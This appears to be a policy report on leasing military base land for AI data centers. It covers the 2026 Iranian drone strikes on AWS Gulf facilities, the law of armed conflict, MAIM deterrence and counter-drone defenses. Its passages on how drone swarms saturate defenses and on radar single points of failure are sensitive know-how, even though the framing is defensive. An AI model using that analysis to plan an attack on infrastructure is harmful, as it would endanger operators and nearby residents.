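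The Army is more likely to become a customer. Nieberg describes the Fort Bliss and Dugway deals as an exchange of land for access to computing power. An Army spokesman told CoStar that the developers would be free to sell excess capacity, so commercial customers would probably use the same campuses. According to Li, the Army eventually wants sites that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data processing and power plants.

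The Army and commercial customers could share a campus without sharing machines or buildings. The Army could put its work in a separate hall with its own guards and network, while commercial customers use a less protected hall next door. The Army did not say in its March announcement which arrangement it wants. The isolated Top Secret campuses in the November round would probably exclude ordinary customers, so a company training a commercial model might not benefit from the extra security.

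### Objections

A private data center can also create security risks for the base because it brings in civilian workers. At Edwards, they would work on the same base as the B-21 test program. The Air Force prefers to give the data center its own fence and entrance, which would keep these workers away from military areas but remove a layer of the data center's protection.

A campus also brings in large amounts of equipment with foreign parts. Li lists supply-chain security among the disputes over the program, and Harris and Harris warn about Chinese parts in transformers, a risk that also exists on bases. The Army asks bidders to address supply-chain risks in their security plans, but such a plan does not show that the owner will catch a part that has been tampered with.

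Leasing also ties up land that the military may later want for training or other work. The services call the parcels underused, and an Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*) that the base's mission is one factor in choosing them. But those judgments reflect present needs, and how the Army fights would change many times during a 50-year lease. The 25-year leases in the November round reduce this problem.

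Residents near the bases have more immediate concerns about noise, water, and local taxes and infrastructure. The Air Force describes data centers as "loud-humming" and says none of the Edwards parcels is near a populated area, but some of the Army's sites are much closer to housing. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that a campus at Fort Hood would probably affect the city of Copperas Cove and some of its water. He also warned that a site on federal land might be exempt from local taxes while requiring more local infrastructure, and that rent paid in kind could make this worse.

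*Pentagon's Military Base Data Center Plans Draw Congressional Scrutiny* (Prior, 2026) reports that members of Congress have objected to how much energy and water the campuses would use. Veterans for Public Lands, an advocacy group, called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army's November offer.

The Army has responded to some of these concerns. It removed land from the Fort Bliss offer for cultural and environmental reasons, and in January it told bidders to explain how they would assess local opposition. The November solicitation requires projects to be at least neutral in their overall water use, and the Army wants them to use sources such as recycled industrial water rather than aquifers.

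## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers, and whether a base attracts or deters attack

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Over the following months, Iran also damaged US bases across the region. The war therefore offers evidence on how badly drones can damage a data center and whether a military base is a safe place to put one.

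A base probably helps protect a data center from trespassers and saboteurs in peacetime, but in a war with a country whose weapons can reach it, the base is more likely to attract an attack than to deter one.

### Fire, power and water

The war began on February 28, when US and Israeli forces attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles against neighboring states, including some that host US bases. The drones that hit the UAE data centers were Shahed 136s, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security. These drones carry explosives and crash into their targets. In Bahrain, the drone landed near the facility. It may have missed, or Iran may have aimed at something else.

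The explosions did only part of the harm. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, and debris started fires. Local fire crews shut off the power supply and the backup generators while they fought the fires, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The fire suppression systems also caused water damage inside the buildings.

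About 60 services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed or faltered, including the basic computing, storage and database services that other companies build on. Tom's Hardware lists the delivery and ride-hailing company Careem, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and several large UAE banks among the businesses affected. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, ride-hailing and payments were disrupted for more than 24 hours. People outside the Gulf noticed little. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts this local disruption with earlier AWS software faults, which caused outages around the world.

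### Two zones out of three

AWS divides each cloud region into at least three zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometers of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work.

The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this broke recovery plans that relied on several zones in the same region, and that customers were responsible for keeping their own backups farther away. The zone system works well against a fire or power failure, which rarely affects two sites on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit both, and a separation of less than 100 kilometers gives little protection against drones that can cross the Gulf.

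Amazon's repair estimates kept growing. It first expected to restore connections within several hours. It then said recovery would take at least a day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems and check that staff could work safely, according to status updates quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. At the end of April, Amazon expected the UAE repairs to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

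On September 15, Amazon gave up on some of the data. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company could not restore anything stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it was also replacing the damaged infrastructure. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, which suggests that it did not expect to reopen that region in 2026.

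### Later strikes and published threats

Repeated attacks caused some of the delay. Iran hit the Bahrain region again a few weeks after the first strikes, and the last reported strike came in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Losing a second Bahrain zone that month took the whole region offline. An internal AWS memo described several zones in Bahrain and Dubai as "hard down", or completely unavailable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*.

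Iran also published lists of targets. On March 11, the Iranian news agency Tasnim posted a list of technology sites it considered legitimate to attack. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* counts 29 targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including facilities of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards later named 18 companies as potential targets, including Apple, Meta, Boeing and the Emirati AI company G42. They accused US technology and AI companies of helping to plan assassinations. They said they would hit a listed company's facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting on the evening of April 1. They also urged people living within a kilometer of the facilities to leave, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*.

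The next day, the Guards said they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, which the city's government denied. Iranian media also reported an attack on an Amazon facility in Bahrain, although Amazon was not among the 18 companies. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a telecommunications company and AWS partner (Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). On April 4, debris from weapons that the UAE had intercepted damaged an Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, without injuring anyone (Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026)). Reports differ on whether the building is an office or a data center, but the damage shows that a successful interception can still harm buildings below.

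On April 3, a general in the Guards published satellite images of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, which is much like the AI campuses planned in the United States. Small Wars Journal reports that he threatened to strike it if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

Iran's reasons for attacking Amazon are disputed. The Guards said they chose the Bahrain facility because it hosted US military work, and Amazon declined to comment. CSIS likewise states that the AWS infrastructure serving Gulf banks was processing US targeting data. But Klonowska and Schmitt found no public evidence that any military used these sites. They add that US rules normally require the military's cloud data to stay in the United States or on Defense Department premises.

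RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says Iran very probably did not know whether the data centers it struck ran military work. The paper suggests Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt any military computing, and make ordinary people feel the war. Iran's other targets fit this explanation. It hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports, according to ACLED's *Gulf's critical infrastructure presents lasting vulnerability*.

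### What carries over to campuses in the United States

The strikes showed that ordinary commercial security does not stop drones. Chan notes that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at AWS sites are meant to keep out intruders. The strikes also showed that a few hits can cause an outage lasting many months, which lends some support to Harris and Harris's estimate that a cheap attack could close a US data center for half a year or more.

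A large AI campus might be harder to replace than the Gulf sites were. A bank with a backup can move its app to Europe. A company that loses a gigawatt of AI chips can restore its model weights from a copy, but it has to find another gigawatt of chips to run at the same scale. That would be difficult because, as one Amazon partner told Haranas, computing capacity for AI is already scarce.

In other ways, the Gulf strikes are a poor guide to the risk in the United States. The Amazon sites were just across the water from Iran. A foreign enemy could reach a campus in Texas or Tennessee only with long-range missiles, a ship or submarine close enough to launch weapons, or people already inside the country. Firing long-range missiles would mean open war with a nuclear power. Using people already inside the country requires much less, so US owners have more reason to worry about a few small drones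 launched nearby than about a repeat of March 1.

The repair times may not apply to the United States either. Amazon was working in a war zone, and Iran struck again while repairs were under way. After a single attack in the United States, crews could start at once and keep working, although they might wait years for a transformer if they had no spare.

The strikes also do not show how well air defenses protect data centers. Amazon's statements cover the drones that hit but not those that Gulf forces shot down, so nobody can calculate an interception rate from them. The statements also do not separate damage to the computers from damage to the power and cooling equipment, so it is hard to know whether a stronger roof over the computer halls would have shortened the outage.

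### When a data center becomes a military objective

Putting a campus on a base can change its legal position in a war. A military objective is an object that the law of armed conflict allows a belligerent to attack. Every other object is civilian, and attacking it deliberately is illegal. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but Klonowska and Schmitt explain that the same rule binds them as customary law. An object must pass both parts of the test:

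- Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
- Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

"Use" covers what a building does now, and "purpose" covers what it will do later. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first part of the test fairly easy to meet. The second part is stricter, because the advantage must be concrete rather than speculative. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat the object as civilian. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) stresses that the attacker must check what a building is for before striking and cannot strike it to find out. Iranian state television gave that reason for the strikes, saying they were meant to identify the data centers' role in supporting enemy forces.

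**A commercial campus on private land** is civilian as long as it does no military work. It stays civilian even if its owner does Pentagon work elsewhere or the military later adopts a model trained there. Anthropic partly built Claude at Amazon's Indiana data center, and the model reportedly helped US forces speed up airstrikes on Iran. When The Intercept asked about the site, Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, said it could become a lawful target if it were currently training the model for military operations. A campus can therefore lose its civilian status even if it is far from any base.

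**The same campus on a base**, still with only commercial customers, is a harder case because location is part of the test for a military objective. Moffet and Travers argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a data center may be a military objective because it is enclosed in a secure military area, but their example is a center placed near military operations to process data for them. A purely commercial tenant has a stronger claim to civilian status because its presence contributes nothing to the fighting.

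That status might not help much if the enemy attacks the rest of the base. Nearby hangars and command posts are military objectives, and an enemy may legally strike them even if it expects to damage civilian property. Under the rule of proportionality, the strike is illegal only if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The campus's power plant could also become a target. If the plant must power the base during a grid failure, as in the Army's November round, it probably contributes to military action, even if every chip on the campus serves commercial customers. The data center would lose power too if an enemy destroyed the plant.

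**A center on a base that runs military work** is the clearest case. It normally meets both parts of the test if it processes intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a center used solely or mainly for military work is a lawful target. The hardened Top Secret campuses the Army most wants would probably fall into this group.

### Buildings that serve soldiers and civilians

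Many data centers could handle both military and civilian work in the same building. The prevailing view is that military use makes the whole building a military objective. Governments and lawyers disagree about what obligations the attacker still has to the civilians who rely on it.

The United States and Israel hold that if a building cannot be attacked in parts, an attacker judging proportionality does not have to count its civilian parts separately. Under this view, an enemy could destroy a hall in which one row of servers did military work and the rest served banks, without weighing the loss of the banks' servers. It would still have to consider harm to people in the building and to other civilian property nearby.

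The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must take the civilian parts into account and take feasible steps to spare them. The attacker might have to disable the military servers by cyberattack, or hit only the part of the building that houses them. Under either view, inconvenience such as being unable to reach a bank account does not count as harm, but injuries caused by the loss of medical services do.

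Moffet and Travers take a stricter view, arguing that bombing a mixed data center risks being indiscriminate, and therefore illegal, because bombs cannot pick out individual servers. They consider the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious. They conclude that the strikes were illegal if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that too little is public for a final verdict.

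The choice between these views matters for US campuses because an enemy could cite the US position to justify attacking them. Under that position, if the Army shares a computer hall with commercial customers, an attacker would not have to weigh damage to the customers' machines separately. Putting the Army in its own building would give the commercial halls a better claim to protection, but only if its power and cooling were also separate. Otherwise an enemy could lawfully attack a chiller plant that serves both.

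The defender has duties as well. A party to a war must take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under its control from the effects of attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this with data centers:

- keep military work out of centers that serve civilians;
- put it in physically separate facilities;
- if neither is possible, at least keep it away from critical civilian data such as health and banking records.

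Klonowska and Schmitt report that a 2017 North Korean attack on South Korea's dedicated military data center did not affect civilian services. Moffet and Travers compare a data center shared by military and civilian users to a munitions factory in a residential area, and want states to physically separate the two uses. Buzatu would accept strict separation within shared systems if physical separation is not feasible.

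The land programs bring civilian buildings closer to military ones. This does not make the leases illegal, because the duty to separate the two applies to parties in an armed conflict and is limited to what is practicable. But nobody can move a gigawatt campus once a war has started, so planners would have to consider separation when they choose the parcel. The Air Force's plan to put each campus outside the base fence would help.

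Legal status protects a campus only from an enemy that respects the law. Such an enemy would have more reason to attack a base than a private site, but one that ignores the law might attack either. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers without any public proof of military use. On March 5, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, and Moffet and Travers say there is too little information to judge whether those strikes were lawful.

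### Whether a base deters attack

Siting a data center on a US base may deter attack, because striking a base is a direct attack on the armed forces and may kill soldiers. The attacker should therefore expect a harsher response than for striking a company's building. This could matter to a government considering deniable sabotage in peacetime, especially if military patrols also raise the chance of catching its agents. It matters less for missiles, because any missile strike on the US mainland would be an act of war, whether it hit a base or a private campus.

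The prospect of a harsher response did not keep bases in the Gulf safe. In *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) checked the damage for the Associated Press (AP) using satellite images and interviews with regional officials. They found that more than 115 strikes by Iran or its allied militias had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 bases and other sites with US equipment through August 2026. On March 1, the day of the first Amazon strikes, a drone killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait.

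A *Washington Post* investigation, relayed by The Jerusalem Post, found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 US military sites. This total is not directly comparable to the AP figure, which counts strikes, but both indicate extensive damage.

The order of attack also matters for proposals to put air defenses beside data centers. Iran first struck aircraft hangars and the radars that detect incoming weapons. It reportedly destroyed a radar in Jordan worth about half a billion dollars, one of only 13 of its type that the Army owned. Later strikes hit warehouses, troop housing, a gym and a store. Expensive defenses may therefore be among the first targets, and a building on a base can be hit even if it has little military value.

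This evidence has limits. The United States had already attacked Iran, so the strikes on bases do not show whether a base would deter an enemy from starting a war. The bases were also within easy reach and held forces that Iran was fighting. A count of strikes leaves out attacks that Iran considered and dropped. Because Iran also hit civilian sites, the figures cannot show that a data center would have been safer in the middle of Dubai than on a base in Kuwait.

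Even so, the case for bases as safe places is weak in a war with China or Russia, where safety matters most. A bomber-testing base such as Edwards could be a target regardless of any data center, and a campus on its perimeter would be exposed to weapons aimed at the runway. An enemy could also shut down the campus without hitting it, since Amazon's Bahrain facility lost power after a drone landed nearby.

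Moving campuses away from cities could still protect city residents, even if it did not protect the campuses. The Intercept compares the spread of possible military data centers with the Cold War placement of nuclear missile silos in thinly populated parts of the Midwest. The silos were expected to draw Soviet missiles toward farmland and away from large cities. This put the people living near the silos at greater risk, and a military data center on a remote base would do the same to nearby residents.

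### Whether rivals would attack to stop an AI project

Iran attacked data centers in response to a war that had already begun. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) predicts attacks for a different reason. It argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed close to giving that rival lasting dominance.

Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. If one country controlled it, other countries could end up at its mercy. If that country lost control of it, everyone could be in danger. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to act before any country succeeded in building it. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. Because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend,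 each country should expect others to stop its bid for dominance, and so not attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centers far from cities and giving rivals some view of their projects.

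If the ability to sabotage data centers keeps rivals calm, as this argument holds, then hardening them against state attack removes that reassurance. A rival that saw a bunker or an air-defense battery going up around a very large AI campus might decide to act before the defenses were finished. Missile defense raised a similar worry during the Cold War, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defenses against each other's missiles. Moving a commercial campus to a military base might also make it look like part of a government project, even if its owner only wanted land and power.

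This argument applies most strongly to deep burial and large missile defenses, which are meant to defeat the attacks on which MAIM depends. It applies less to fences, vetting and defenses against small drones, which would do little to stop a major power with missiles and so should not alarm one much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want better protection of model weights, to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

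In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND (2025) question MAIM's comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack. Sabotage would have to come first, against a country that had not attacked anyone, which makes it closer to preventive war. A country that bombed data centers in the United States would risk a nuclear response, so a threat to bomb them might not be believed. If so, hardening the data centers would take away less reassurance than the MAIM argument suggests.

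Rivals may also not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a state cannot reliably see how close another is to superintelligence, so it might miss the decisive moment or attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* that a threat deters only if the line is drawn where both sides can tell when someone has crossed it, and early enough to respond.

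Hardening could also make a crisis safer. If a few cheap drones could cripple a rival's AI program, a government would be tempted to use them early. Better protection would reduce that temptation. Strategists made the same case for hardened missile silos, which gave each side less to gain from striking first. The comparison is imperfect because a silo protects a country's ability to retaliate, while a hardened AI campus could also protect the bid for dominance that its rivals fear.

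The Gulf war only partly supports the MAIM argument. It showed that governments on both sides of a conflict will attack data centers, and Iran's threat against Stargate showed that they will use an AI campus as leverage. But Iran made that threat to protect its power plants, not to stop OpenAI from building a more capable model, and no government has yet openly bombed a data center to prevent an AI breakthrough.

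## Defense against drones

The most likely drone threat to an inland US campus is a few small drones launched nearby. In recent wars, good defenses have stopped most attack drones but not all. US law allows campus owners to watch a hostile drone but generally prohibits them from disabling it, even over their own property.

Soldiers are allowed to disable drones at many military sites, so drone defense is probably where federal land could help a data center most. But this power belongs to the government, and a commercial tenant does not automatically benefit from it.

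### Which drones could reach an inland site

Most small drones run on batteries, and many are sold to the public. They usually fly only a few kilometers, so an attacker has to launch them near the target. Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, said in May 2026 that he worried about a domestic terrorist using a $3,000 drone against a data center, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. Attorney General Todd Blanche says the FBI arrested five men who planned to use drones carrying explosives near a sports event at the White House in June. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no names or case details.

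States can use small drones too. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine secretly trucked more than 100 drones into Russia and launched them near airbases. An attacker who could do the same in the United States could reach a campus anywhere in the country.

Long-range attack drones resemble small aircraft. The Shahed-136 is about 3.5 meters long with a 2.5-meter wingspan, according to The Nightly's *Iran's Shahed drone*, and flies a programmed route to its target. Iran would need a ship offshore or a hidden launch site on land to use it against the United States. In March 2026, the FBI circulated unverified information that Iran hoped to launch drones at California from a ship. Newsweek cautions that the alert was not evidence that such an attack was imminent or even feasible.

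A campus far inland is harder to reach from the sea because drones would have to cross hundreds of kilometers of US territory, where someone might notice them. But the country does not yet have complete low-altitude detection. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, called cheap nationwide detection his top near-term priority, according to the news site DroneXL (2026).

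### From detection to defeat

A counter-drone system uses sensors to find drones and weapons, jammers or tools that take control of them to stop them. Its crew often has a minute or two to detect a drone, identify it, decide what to do and defeat it. For example, a drone flying at 20 meters per second reaches the campus 100 seconds after sensors detect it two kilometers away.

Every type of sensor misses some drones. Radar can confuse a small drone with a bird, and cameras need clear air. Microphones have to pick out a drone's motors over the noise of a data center's chillers. Radio sensors detect the signals between a drone and its operator, but not a drone that flies a programmed route without transmitting. Military sensors can also be out of date. RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK* describes aging US radars in the Middle East that could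 barely detect drones.

Hostile drones are difficult to identify because most drones are harmless. Americans had registered more than a million drones by December 2024. During the 2026 World Cup, federal agencies detected more than 1,600 unauthorized drones in the US host cities and seized more than 700, but arrested only about a dozen people. In late 2024, the FBI received more than 5,000 tips about mysterious drones over New Jersey and nearby states. Officials concluded that people had seen planes, helicopters, stars and lawful drones.

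Lawful drones can broadcast their identity by radio, which helps guards rule them out as threats, but an attacker is unlikely to do so. In early 2026 the military mistakenly shot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone, according to a report carried by Newswav.

Someone with legal authority then has to judge whether the drone is a threat. A trained crew on duty at a base may be able to do this in seconds, but a private campus that has to call the police probably cannot.

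The table compares the main ways to defeat a drone. The costs cover only what the defender uses up per shot, not the equipment or its crew.

| Method | What it does | General limits | Cost per shot | Risk to aircraft and neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Blocks the drone's radio link or satellite navigation | Weak against drones that need neither | Mostly electricity | Can disrupt aircraft navigation and communications |
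| Takeover | Sends commands that make the drone land or leave | Needs a control link that the equipment can imitate | Mostly electricity | Low if the drone lands safely |
| Guns | Destroy drones at close range | Short range; limited ammunition | The rounds fired | Stray rounds and falling debris |
| Interceptor drones | Ram a drone or explode beside it | Must be fast enough to catch it | One interceptor, usually lost | Debris; possible collision with aircraft |
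| Lasers | Burn through a drone | One target at a time; fog, rain and dust weaken the beam | About $3 | The beam continues past a missed target |
| Microwaves | Damage or upset a drone's electronics, sometimes several drones at once | Short range; shielding helps the drone | Mostly electricity | May disrupt other electronics nearby |

Takeover is the most attractive method near homes or an airport because nothing has to explode or fall. It works best against an ordinary hobby drone, the kind a careless pilot or an unskilled attacker would use. Neither takeover nor radio jamming works against a drone that navigates by itself. Jamming satellite navigation may still throw such a drone off course. However, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) warns that jamming can also disrupt the GPS, radar and communications of passing airliners.

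A site that expects drones without radio links needs a way to physically destroy them. RUSI reports that US forces in the Middle East relied on automatic cannon as a last line of defense and also deployed a $100,000 interceptor. Passive barriers such as nets and cages can stop some of the small drones that get past these defenses.

The figure of $3 per laser shot comes from the Army. Ross wants to know the full cost of running such weapons, and five bases, including Fort Bliss, are due to host lasers and microwave weapons for a year to help find out. A live-fire competition was due to follow at Dugway in December. Fort Bliss and Dugway are the two bases where the Army has picked data center developers, but the weapons will not necessarily protect the developers' campuses.

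### Results from Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine publishes the most detailed results against long-range drones. The share it stopped rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026). Interceptor drones were an important reason for the increase. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine flew nearly 55 percent more interceptor missions in March than in February, and that interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May.

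Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. In October it launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones of all kinds, and Ukraine destroyed 4,859, or 75 percent. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives separate rates of 66 percent for jet-powered drones and 89 percent for conventional ones, which implies that about 60 percent of the drones were jet-powered. The overall rate therefore fell mainly because Russia used more jet-powered drones, while Ukraine's defenses still worked nearly as well as before against conventional ones.

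Ukraine has since caught up somewhat. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jet-powered drones and neutralized 91 percent of the other drones in one week of late November. It did not shoot down the remaining 255 jet-powered drones. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that the rate for jet-powered drones was 80 percent by early December. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called the 20 percent still not shot down "a bloody awful situation" for the air defense forces.

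The United Arab Emirates did better early in the Iran war, intercepting 1,342 of the 1,422 drones it had detected by March 8, 2026, or 94 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The other 80 included the ones that hit Amazon's data centers. NDTV's *The Curious Reason Iran Eased Down Its 'Drone Swarms' After March 9* puts the rate at about 88 percent on March 9 and 10, when Iran sent far fewer weapons, and suggests that small groups may be harder to detect than a large swarm. The country stopped publishing the rate after March 11, so it is not clear whether the decline continued.

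These are the defenders' own figures, and a single campus is unlikely to match them. Ukraine used fighter aircraft, missile units, mobile gun teams, interceptor drones and jamming, which gave it several chances to stop a drone along its route. Guards at a campus might get only one chance, at the end of the route. But a drone that gets past the defenses may still crash or miss, so the share that gets through is larger than the share that does damage.

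No comparable rate exists for small drones over the United States. The World Cup seizures mostly involved people who were not trying to evade anyone. The Army says its laser has cut drug cartels' drone flights by 75 percent, but that figure doesn't measure how often the laser hit its targets.

Cost also limits these defenses. Air-defense interceptors used by Israel and the Gulf states cost $3 million to $12 million each, according to US budget documents cited by The Nightly. Iran's cheap drones cost about $35,000 each, so 50 of them cost less than one interceptor. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* finds that Iran used large waves partly to make defenders use up their expensive weapons. The cost gap may be narrowing. *CENTCOM commander says Iran no longer uses cheap UAVs* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the US commander in the region told Congress in May that Iran no longer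 used such cheap drones.

### How many drones get through

Suppose N drones attack and the defense stops each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average, N(1−p) drones get through. The chance that none gets through is p^N, because the defense has to succeed all N times.

If 50 drones attack and the defense has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, an average of 2.5 get through. The chance of stopping all 50 is only about 8 percent. The table gives the average number that get through, followed by the chance that none does.

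| Drones in the attack | 90% stopped | 95% stopped | 99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3; 73% | 0.15; 86% | 0.03; 97% |
| 10 | 1; 35% | 0.5; 60% | 0.1; 90% |
| 50 | 5; 0.5% | 2.5; 8% | 0.5; 61% |

Equipment that works well against three drones can work poorly against 50. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 50, the defense would need a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each one, well above any rate that Ukraine or the Emirates reported.

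The formula assumes that the defense can engage every drone. If the defense has only 40 interceptors and fires one at each drone, an average of two of the first 40 drones get through. It cannot engage the last ten, so an average of 12 get through in total. This saturation of the defense guarantees some hits unless all the drones that get through miss their targets.

If each interceptor has a 95 percent chance of success, firing two at every drone raises the chance of stopping all 50 to about 88 percent. The 100 interceptors would cost $10 million at RUSI's figure of $100,000 each. Firing a second interceptor only when the first misses would take 52 or 53 on average, but the crew needs enough time to see the miss and fire again.

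Lasers do not run out of ammunition, but the time they need for each drone limits how many they can engage. If a laser needs ten seconds per drone and the whole group arrives within 100 seconds, it can engage only ten of them.

Failures that affect the whole defense are worse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the radar is out of order and every drone gets through. The average number that get through in the 50-drone example then rises from 2.5 to 7.25. Extra interceptors would not solve this, because the crew could not aim them without radar. However many the site bought, its chance of stopping every drone could not exceed 90 percent.

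In the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, the radar was reportedly not working, and RUSI says the site lacked layered defenses even though it had interceptors. A new type of drone can also leave a site exposed if it is too fast for every interceptor there, as Russia's jet-powered drones nearly were for many of Ukraine's interceptors. Adding a second kind of sensor and a different kind of weapon may therefore protect a site better than doubling its stock of one type of interceptor.

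### Who may legally disable a drone

Shooting down or seizing a drone can be a federal crime because the law protects drones as aircraft. Jamming or hacking one can break communications and computer-crime laws, and intercepting its control signals can break wiretap law. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that government agencies therefore need special permission from Congress to do these things.

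Owners may still use cameras, microphones and radar to watch for drones. The law on radio sensors is less clear. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the government to confirm that owners may use radio sensors to track drones, as long as the sensors do not capture sensitive information.

In May 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for limits on drone flights nearby. A restriction would help guards identify an attacker, because fewer lawful drones would be in the area, but it would not stop the attacker. Applicants would have to describe drone activity near the site over the previous 24 months. Crenshaw and Roberti argue that most could not do this without radio sensors.

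### Military bases and their tenants

The Defense Department's power comes from 10 U.S.C. 130i, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* in the U.S. Code. It lets the defense secretary authorize troops, civilian employees and trained contractors to track, jam, take over or destroy a drone that threatens a covered facility. A covered facility is a site at which federal law lets a named agency disable drones. To count as one under this law, a site must meet three conditions:

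- the secretary has identified it through a risk assessment, in consultation with the transportation secretary about the airspace;
- it is in the United States or its territories;
- it directly relates to a listed mission, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defense or the military's major test ranges.

Some bases have not qualified in the past. According to Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's inspector general found that this left them with little or no ability to respond to drones, and that leaders were confused about which sites were covered. An official account published by Air University blames "unclear and inconsistent policies" and says the Pentagon had resolved one of the inspector general's recommendations by late February 2026.

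The rules have since become more flexible. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on a December 2025 memo, says commanders may act beyond the fence line and treat unauthorized surveillance as a threat. More officials can also decide which sites are covered, and DefenseScoop reports that they include the top leaders of the military services.

The law does not specify whether it covers a private tenant's data center. Its broadest category includes property the Defense Department owns, leases or operates, if the public lacks regular, unrestricted access. The defense secretary must determine that each site is "critical to the national defense" and certify this to Congress, the attorney general and the transportation secretary.

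Land under an enhanced use lease might qualify as Defense Department property, because the military still owns it. The tenant's fence might also satisfy the condition on public access. It is harder to show that the campus is critical to the national defense. The case would be strong for a campus that processes Top Secret data. For a campus with only commercial customers, the secretary would have to conclude that the country's defense depends on commercial AI computing at that site. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced such a decision for any data center tenant.

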